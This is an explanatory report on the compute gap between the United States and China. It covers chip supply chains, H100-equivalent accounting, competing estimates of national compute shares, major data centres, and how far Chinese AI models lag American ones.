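# Compute asymmetry and the AI race: how a lead in chips becomes strategic advantage, and why states that are behind may turn to sabotage or threats

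## Chips, computing power and the states that hold them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and states hold it very unequally. According to *AI chips*, a running collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

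Strategists care about this imbalance, or compute asymmetry, because more chips may yield more capable AI, which may yield economic and military power. A state that expects to fall under a rival's power then has reasons to act early, by stealing the rival's work, or by damaging its data centres or threatening to. Each of these steps is open to dispute, and much of the dispute is about how many chips there are, what kind they are and who holds them.

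Talent, data and better algorithms also drive progress in AI, but know-how crosses borders far more easily than hardware does. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, points out that compute is physical and passes through a narrow supply chain, which gives governments a way to control it. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likens compute to the oil and steel of earlier wars because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to armies as well as economies. Unlike oil left in the ground, however, chips become outdated. Developers stopped training frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

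### Training a model and running it

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training the model and using it both consist mainly of multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does a great many in parallel. The main American AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and the main Chinese one is Huawei's Ascend.

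To train a model, a developer feeds it data, measures how wrong its outputs are and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this on thousands of chips working together, often for months. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4 (2023) reportedly on 25,000 newer ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which surveyed over 500 machines, found that by early 2025 the largest had more than 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

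Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its finished weights to answer questions. A developer pays to train each model once, but the cost of running it grows with the number of users and questions. A state that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces therefore needs chips long after training has ended.

Training a model and running it strain different parts of the chip. A chip package holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and beside them stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's weights and feed them to the logic. The speed of the arithmetic usually limits training, while the speed of the memory usually limits running a model, as *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. It was published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours tight controls on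 chip sales. Memory matters more when running a model because, although the model can take in a whole question at once, which is mostly arithmetic, it produces the answer piece by piece, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each piece.

Running models is now also part of developing them. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and they improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding its successes. A chip suited only to running models therefore also helps developers at the frontier. IFP's *The H20 Problem* made this argument in 2025 against rules that still treated training as the main concern.

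### Counting chips: the H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's 2022 chip, which became the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

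Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy. It is based on chips' specification sheets and leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and software.

Nvidia's H20 shows how much memory can matter. Nvidia designed the chip after the 2023 American export rules, which capped arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. So Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed and fitted the best memory available, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. By IFP's comparison, the H200, which has the same logic die as the H100, has almost six times the H20's processing power, so an H20 counts as roughly a sixth of an H100e. Yet IFP also puts the H20 at 20 percent faster than the H100 for running models. IFP estimates that China had around a million H20s by the spring of 2025. They count as about 160,000 H100e, but for running models they might do the work of 1.2 million H100s.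 That sevenfold gap is large enough to matter, though it is probably near the upper end, since it would shrink for any work that relies on arithmetic.

Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to Nvidia's H100 on paper, but researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that it performed about 60 percent as well, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Software accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese programming tools as unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's long-established software.

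The H100e count leaves out the connections between chips, which matter because chips on a shared job sit idle while they wait for one another's results. Epoch AI regards connections as perhaps Huawei's most competitive area. Huawei links 384 Ascend chips into a single fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips.

Measuring in H100e therefore understates China's H20s and overstates its Ascends, and nobody knows exactly how far the two errors cancel. Epoch AI's sales estimates are also uncertain, with 90 percent intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. A twofold lead in H100e might mean little, but the American lead over China is several times larger than that.

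### From blueprint to data centre

The supply chain begins with design. Nvidia's chips provided over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with Google second and Amazon, AMD and Huawei behind. All but Huawei are American. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, and designers tailor it to one factory's process from the start, so a firm that can no longer use that factory cannot simply send the same design to another.

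Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which by IAPS's estimate makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Production takes hundreds of steps on thin discs of silicon. The critical step is lithography, in which a machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and the factory repeats the process layer by layer.

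The factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to make the finest patterns, with features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use an older generation. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

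High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production worldwide. Huawei is even more constrained. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and estimates that half of them will use a slower substitute because Huawei cannot get enough HBM.

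The logic and memory chips must then go into one package, side by side on a slab of silicon whose thousands of fine wires connect them. TSMC does this too, using a technique it calls CoWoS, so its customers depend on it for both the logic chips and the packaging. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

Finished chips still need a building, network switches, cooling and electricity. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

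Several states can therefore block a step in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands hosts the only maker of EUV machines, Taiwan has most of the advanced fabrication, and South Korea has two of the three big memory firms. The United States has the longest reach because it can block steps outside its territory. Its rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, and it works with allies to restrict sales of chip-making machines and HBM to China.

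Every government controls its own land and electricity grid, and no foreign supplier can cut these off as it can cut off chips. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, while Egan warns that slow permits and limited energy could hold back American construction. Abundant power cannot train AI models without chips, but it means the American position is weakest at this last stage of the supply chain.

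### Three meanings of a lead

A state's compute lead over another can be measured by total stock of chips, chips added each year, or largest single cluster, and the three ratios differ widely. The American stock is about seven times China's, based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share. For yearly additions, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026 and Huawei to make 880,000, a ratio of 26 to 1. But this ratio compares two companies, and Nvidia sells to many countries while China also gets chips from abroad. For single clusters, Epoch AI's figures are around 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2 in Tennessee and about 130,000 for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, a ratio of between eight and nine to one.

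A state's total stock of chips determines how many copies of a model it can run and how many experiments its researchers can try at once. But older chips soon become a small share of the world's stock, because the capacity of the AI chips sold has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, and few chips are retired, each year's new chips will make up 60 percent of all the capacity ever delivered (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years' chips 84 percent. A state that held 10 percent of the world's stock and then received nothing more would hold 4 percent a year later. People who argue about cutting off a rival therefore focus more on yearly additions than on the stock.

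Who can train the largest model depends partly on who has the largest cluster, because training is easiest with all the chips in one place. The largest single-site cluster has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024. A state with fewer chips than its rival can still have the larger cluster if it concentrates them while the rival's are scattered among competing firms. Big sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of buildings at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images that show cooling fans running.

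All three ratios assign a chip either to the state where it is located or to the home state of the firm that owns it. Neither method is entirely reliable. American rules have let Chinese companies rent American chips over the internet even when they could not buy them, and a count of chips in China does not include this remote access. A government also does not automatically control the compute inside its borders. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and the US government would have to buy, borrow or seize capacity from firms like these before using it.

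### Who counts as behind

A trailing state is any state with much less compute than the leader. "Smaller" here refers only to compute, so China counts as a smaller state despite its large population, industry and army.

China is the only trailing state with chip designers, factories and memory makers that can supply a large AI industry, though with inferior products, so it can hope to catch up. It is also a great power with nuclear weapons, and if it concludes that it can't catch up, it has the means to hurt the leader in many ways.

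Middle powers have real economic or military weight but no frontier AI industry of their own. Egan singles out the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil, Britain and Australia as partners for Washington to court. The classification is rough, since Britain and India also have nuclear weapons. These states' access to advanced chips depends largely on American permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of compute to most of the world, but the Trump administration later withdrew the rule. A deal in May 2025 allowed the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and build a five-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI projects that the Emirati site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, will have two million H100e by the start of 2028, nearly twice the computing power of Colossus 2. G42, an Emirati company, is to own the site, and OpenAI is to use it.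 A middle power may thus host one of the world's largest clusters but have little say over what it is used for.

Some states, such as Iran, have almost no place in the AI economy but have the military reach to threaten their neighbours. None of the firms that dominate the supply chain is Iranian, and Epoch AI's list of large AI data centres has none in Iran, though it includes sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. But Iran is on the Gulf, close to where the Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to build data centres. In April 2026, during the war there, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide growth of compute, but that it could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI.

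## How large the American lead is

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to about 15 percent, while most estimates give the United States more than 70 percent. Neither government publishes a full inventory, so researchers piece one together from customs records, company accounts, court cases and satellite photographs. Their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about which compute to count as Chinese.

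### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, published in October 2026, counts chips by where they end up, using trade records and domestic production figures. It puts the United States' share at 72 percent and China's at roughly 10 percent. Trade records may also capture some smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

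Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns each chip to the company that owns it, using chip makers' sales, financial filings and analysts' estimates. On this measure Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

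A third approach is to count everything Chinese developers can use, however they came by it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It adds up four sources:

- foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, about 460,000 H100e;
- smuggled chips, about 450,000;
- chips of Chinese design, about 900,000, more than three quarters of them Huawei's;
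- chips rented in other countries, just over a million.

China's total is 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with a range of 9 to 24 percent. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China's developers would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. Legal purchases are well documented, but the estimate for rented chips is mostly guesswork. It ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million and includes an allowance for undiscovered deals.

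Adding up ChinaTalk's own figures in three ways comes close to all three published shares:

| What counts as Chinese compute | H100e | Share of 20 million | Closest published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally bought foreign chips and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% | Epoch AI, by owner: just over 5% |
| The same, plus other Chinese designs and smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% | Epoch AI, by location: about 10% |
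| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% | ChinaTalk, by access: 14% |

So the three shares are largely compatible, and the right one depends on the question. The bottom row is the one to use for what Chinese laboratories can do today, and the middle row is for what China would still have if the United States stopped foreign data centres from serving Chinese customers.

Smuggling could still change the middle row substantially. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, which would add only one percentage point. But its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the top of that range would raise the share of chips inside China to about 15 percent.

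The size of the American lead depends on how compute is counted. By location, the United States has about seven times as much as China. By ownership, the five largest American holders alone have around 14 times as much as all Chinese companies together. If everything China can rent is counted as Chinese, the American lead is at most six to one, and only if the United States can use every other chip in the world.

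### Chips by number

By far the smallest American lead comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its author, Barath Harithas, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a lead of three to one. (The paper also gives 4.8 million for China in one place, but its itemised figures add up to 4.6 million.)

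This count does not adjust for chip speed. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were Nvidia's weakened H20s and B20s. If all of them were H20s, they would equal fewer than 300,000 H100 equivalents by ChinaTalk's conversion. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in the number of chips.

The projection also assumed deliveries that later rules interrupted. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.5 million H20s were sold before the American ban of April 2025. The two sources disagree even about the older A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold in China until late 2023: CSIS estimates that China has 790,000 of them, and ChinaTalk fewer than 240,000. Both numbers rely on outside estimates of Nvidia's sales, and they are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong. CSIS's three-to-one ratio is therefore a poor measure of the lead in compute, though it is a useful reminder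 of how many chips China has to work with.

### China's official totals

China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 and ranked it second in the world, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The industry ministry's figure for June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops, according to Lin and Zhang's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). By the end of September it was 2,592 exaflops, up 146 percent in a year, according to WAM's *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026).

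An exaflop total is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the calculations, because a chip does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, gave the figure for March 2026 at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs about one petaflop, a thousandth of an exaflop, at that precision. If the other totals are also at 16-bit precision, China had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 8 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. That is close to the middle row of the table, which gives both estimates some support because the National Data Administration and the outside analysts worked separately.

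The official figures give no sign that China is catching up. China's total rose by 63 percent between December 2025 and September 2026, a pace that would roughly double it in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025.

Comparing computing totals measured at different precisions can produce very large errors. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared China's official total with the country's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers. But the Top500 ranks machines on a 64-bit test and includes only those whose owners submit results, which operators of AI data centres seldom do, so the gap is not evidence of hidden chips. CSIS makes a milder version of the same mistake. It compares a Chinese target of 300 exaflops for 2025 with 8,840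 exaflops at American laboratories, and concludes that the Americans had 30 times as much. The American figure counts each H100 as four petaflops, about four times its ordinary 16-bit speed. The AI total that China later reported for 2025 was also five times the target.

### Peak speed and real output

Every figure so far describes what chips could do at full speed, but many do much less. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated that average utilisation of graphics processors in China's computing centres was below 30 percent, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). American developers were short of chips in the first half of 2026, when Epoch AI noted that the price of renting them had risen by about 30 percent. If Tencent is right, much of China's capacity is in the wrong place or is of a kind that its best developers do not want.

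The world total includes chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that measures chips' memory and the connections between them as well as their peak speed. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by peak 8-bit speed alone had grown 2.6-fold. The newest chips are evidently better at running agents than their H100e rating suggests. Since American companies buy most of these chips, the American lead in running agents is probably larger than the lead in H100e, although the fast memory of China's H20s works in China's favor.

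### How concentrated each country's compute is

National totals don't measure how much compute any one developer can use. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

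Much of this capacity has nothing to do with frontier models. Google rents about half of its compute to cloud customers, and Meta uses a great deal of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five leading American laboratories used at the end of 2025, for research, training and running models:

| Laboratory | H100e in use | 90 percent range |
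|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably in operation. OpenAI alone used roughly as much compute as was physically inside China. So China could equip one laboratory on the American scale, but only by giving it nearly all the chips in the country.

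### Whether one well-supplied laboratory is enough

Harithas argues in a CSIS paper that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the best American models. He says China does not need parity with the United States to do this, just as a nuclear power can deter a rival that has more warheads. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. He judged that China could already build a cluster of that size, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000–500,000 chips and beyond. He expected the strategy to fail only in the longer run, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips and a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestically made ones would no longer be enough.

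Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a fair test of how large the American lead is. Huawei is China's leading chip designer, and the site uses Huawei's own chips and is part of a state programme to move computing to regions with cheap power. It does well by number of chips, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which summarises an Epoch AI study of the site.

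Epoch AI rates Horinger's computing power at 81,000 H100e, only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. An American site, Colossus 1, had reached 100,000 H100e by September 2024, so Horinger was still smaller in the summer of 2026 than the American leader had been two years earlier. Horinger was also slower to build. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023 and took 34 months to reach 81,000 H100e. SpaceXAI began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025 and reached 1.1 million H100e in only 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

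The gap is not about to close either. Epoch AI projects that the Horinger data center in China will have computing power equivalent to 141,000 H100 chips in early 2028, and that Colossus 2 in the United States will have the equivalent of 1.8 million a year earlier.

Horinger is held back by its chips rather than by electricity. It gets 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts of computing equipment, while Colossus 2 gets nearly two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Chip efficiency will matter as much at Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, for two unnamed internet companies. Its developer put up the first 120 megawatts in under a year and plans 800 by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. At 800 megawatts, Galaxy would hold about 380,000 H100e with chips as efficient as Horinger's, or about 940,000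 with chips like those at Colossus 2. Either figure would put China much closer to the American frontier than Horinger does, if someone can supply the chips.

These estimates depend on satellite images, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to change the conclusion that the American lead is large. Epoch AI measured Horinger's cooling equipment in the images, worked out how much heat it could remove and inferred the power supply from that. It then checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, such estimates of power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size could change the order of the largest sites, since Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site now draws only slightly more power than Colossus 2, but it could hardly turn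 a fourteenfold gap in computing power into a small one.

Still, Horinger is only one site. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, and there may be others that nobody outside China has identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited. CSIS suggests that China could disguise a large cluster's power use by placing it at an aluminium smelter or beside a hydroelectric dam, and that Washington might learn of a breakthrough a year or two late. But even if satellites missed the building, counts of chip supply would include most of the cluster's chips, with smuggled chips the main exception.

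A Chinese laboratory could also train its model abroad, on rented chips that are often newer than any it can buy at home. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips would work for large training runs, because of communication delays. That objection is strong if the chips are scattered across many sites but weak if a company rents a single large cluster, where the chips communicate mainly with one another and the distance to China hardly matters.

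The wide spread of China's chips is stronger evidence against CSIS's view. At the end of September 2026 China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. The state has built a platform to pool computing power across the country, but at the end of 2025 it could direct only 110,000 petaflops, about 7 percent of the official total, by Global Times' figures. Official targets for single clusters are also modest. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for up to 100,000 chips in each, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the first domestically produced cluster of that size. Future chips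 will be faster, so a cluster of 100,000 will have more computing power than it would today. CSIS would add that Beijing may set unthreatening targets on purpose.

CSIS is probably right that China could gather enough chips in one laboratory to train frontier models. A third of the compute inside the country would come to about 600,000 H100e, which is what SpaceXAI, a developer of frontier models, used at the end of 2025. American sites also divide their compute among users. Anthropic and the software company Cursor, for example, share Colossus 2 with its owner. But CSIS also forecast that China might keep pace with the largest American clusters, and outsiders have not found a Chinese site that does. Concentrating chips in one laboratory would also help only with building the best model. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and a country that put most of its chips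 into a single laboratory would have few left for running the model it built.

### What is left for everyone else

If the United States has 72 percent of the compute and China has 10 percent, all other states share the remaining 18 percent. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, that is about 3.6 million, less than Google alone owns. Split equally among ten states, it would be 360,000 each, about a fifth of what OpenAI used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covered large machines rather than all chips, found that 75 percent of the computing power in its 2025 dataset was American and 15 percent was Chinese, which leaves 10 percent for all other states.

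These states also do not control all the chips on their soil. American cloud companies own data centres in many of them, and Chinese companies rent about a million H100e, some of it in Malaysia and its neighbours. The available count of compute by owner does not list these states separately. About 24 percent of the world's compute belongs to neither the five big American companies nor China, and part of that belongs to other American firms, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave.

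## How more chips become more capable AI

More chips can lead to better AI by allowing larger training runs, more experiments, more running copies of a finished model, and more use of AI to speed up AI research. By a simple calculation, the American lead in chips should put American AI about two years ahead. But testers find the best Chinese models only about four to nine months behind, so the value of the chip lead depends on why the two figures differ.

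### Larger training runs

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimates that this number has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

More operations allow a larger model, more data or both. The effect is regular enough for researchers to call it a scaling law. In its simplest form:

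error = E + k × C^(−α)

Here "error" is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, C is training compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers estimate the constants k and α from smaller runs. The exponent α is small, and if it is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11 percent of the error above E, and another tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what is left. Equal percentage cuts in that error therefore take equal multiples of compute, which is why analysts compare states by the ratio of their compute rather than the difference. The law is only a loose guide to what a model can do, since a small drop in prediction error may bring a large gain in one skill and none in another.

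The law describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but developers now use much more compute on post-training, a later stage that includes rewarding the model when it succeeds. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates from the consultancy SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute. Post-training's share was on course to rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026, and pre-training's share to fall from 67 percent to 7 percent.

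### Experiments and working copies

The training run that produces a released model is a small part of a developer's chip use. Researchers first try many ideas on a small scale and discard most of them, and more chips let them try more ideas at once. Qian writes that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to experiment, and that this makes it harder for the laboratories to recruit people who work in the United States. Outsiders can't easily measure this disadvantage because laboratories seldom publish their failed experiments.

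More chips also let a developer run more copies of a finished model and give each copy longer to work on a problem. But more running time can only partly make up for a weaker model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could read and write up to 100 million tokens, or small pieces of text. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

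### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Analysts combine chips and algorithms in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method halves the operations a task needs, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites estimates that physical compute was growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing 13.8-fold a year.

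A comparison of individual models suggests a similar gain in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. GPT-4 scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth as many operations and scores 137. Efficiency therefore rose at least sixfold in two years, or 2.5-fold a year, and the gain is larger if we account for DeepSeek-V3's higher score. Some of that gain may have come from copying other models' answers rather than from better algorithms.

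### Turning a ratio into years

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the trailing state, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The leader had as much as the trailing state has now t years ago, where g^t = R. So:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI finds that new chip capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the national ratio of 7.2 corresponds to a lag of ln(7.2) / ln(2.5), or about 2.2 years.

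This calculation uses the growth rate of yearly additions to estimate the growth rate of the whole stock. The two rates are the same only when growth is steady. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and using that rate instead shortens the lag to 1.8 years.

Halving the ratio to 3.6 would shorten the lag by only nine months, so errors in the ratio matter less than one might expect. The growth rate, however, matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that yearly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and at that pace a ratio of 7.2 would mean a lag of only 13 months. The same lead in chips therefore gives a longer lead in time when growth is slower. Growth could slow for the leading laboratories within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's supply, and OpenAI cannot keep taking a larger share forever.

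The formula also leaves out algorithms. China today can use today's methods on its chips, while the United States of two years ago had only older ones. If both states always have the same methods, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the lag becomes:

lag in years = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

If efficiency triples each year, the spread of methods alone could cut the predicted lag by more than half, from 2.2 years to just under one, but only if methods spread almost immediately.

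### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers usually measure how far Chinese models lag by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between their releases. Many tests compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also runs its own tests.

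| Tester | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Leading open models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 of June 2026, matched with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

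Some published comparisons make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October. It compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4.

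Two models can differ greatly in ability even when their test scores are only a few percentage points apart, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 90 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that on a task V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

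CAISI is part of the American government, so it is not neutral. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas developers can choose theirs afterwards. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published 35 results for its Kimi K3 model in July, and that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. When AISI and CAISI then tested K3 on developing software exploits, it did far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That result comes from only 41 tasks, and CAISI notes that its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models.

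All these lags also run from release dates. They leave out any better model that a company is still keeping to itself.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known case of a laboratory that did well with few chips. Days after it released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion in a single day. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024.

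DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million.

The claim is believable. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that many hours allow about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used a third of that, which is a plausible utilization rate for a large training run. CSIS adds that many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow connections, as one would expect from a team that worked with H800s. DeepSeek may still have had other chips. Some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on H100s, which American rules banned from China.

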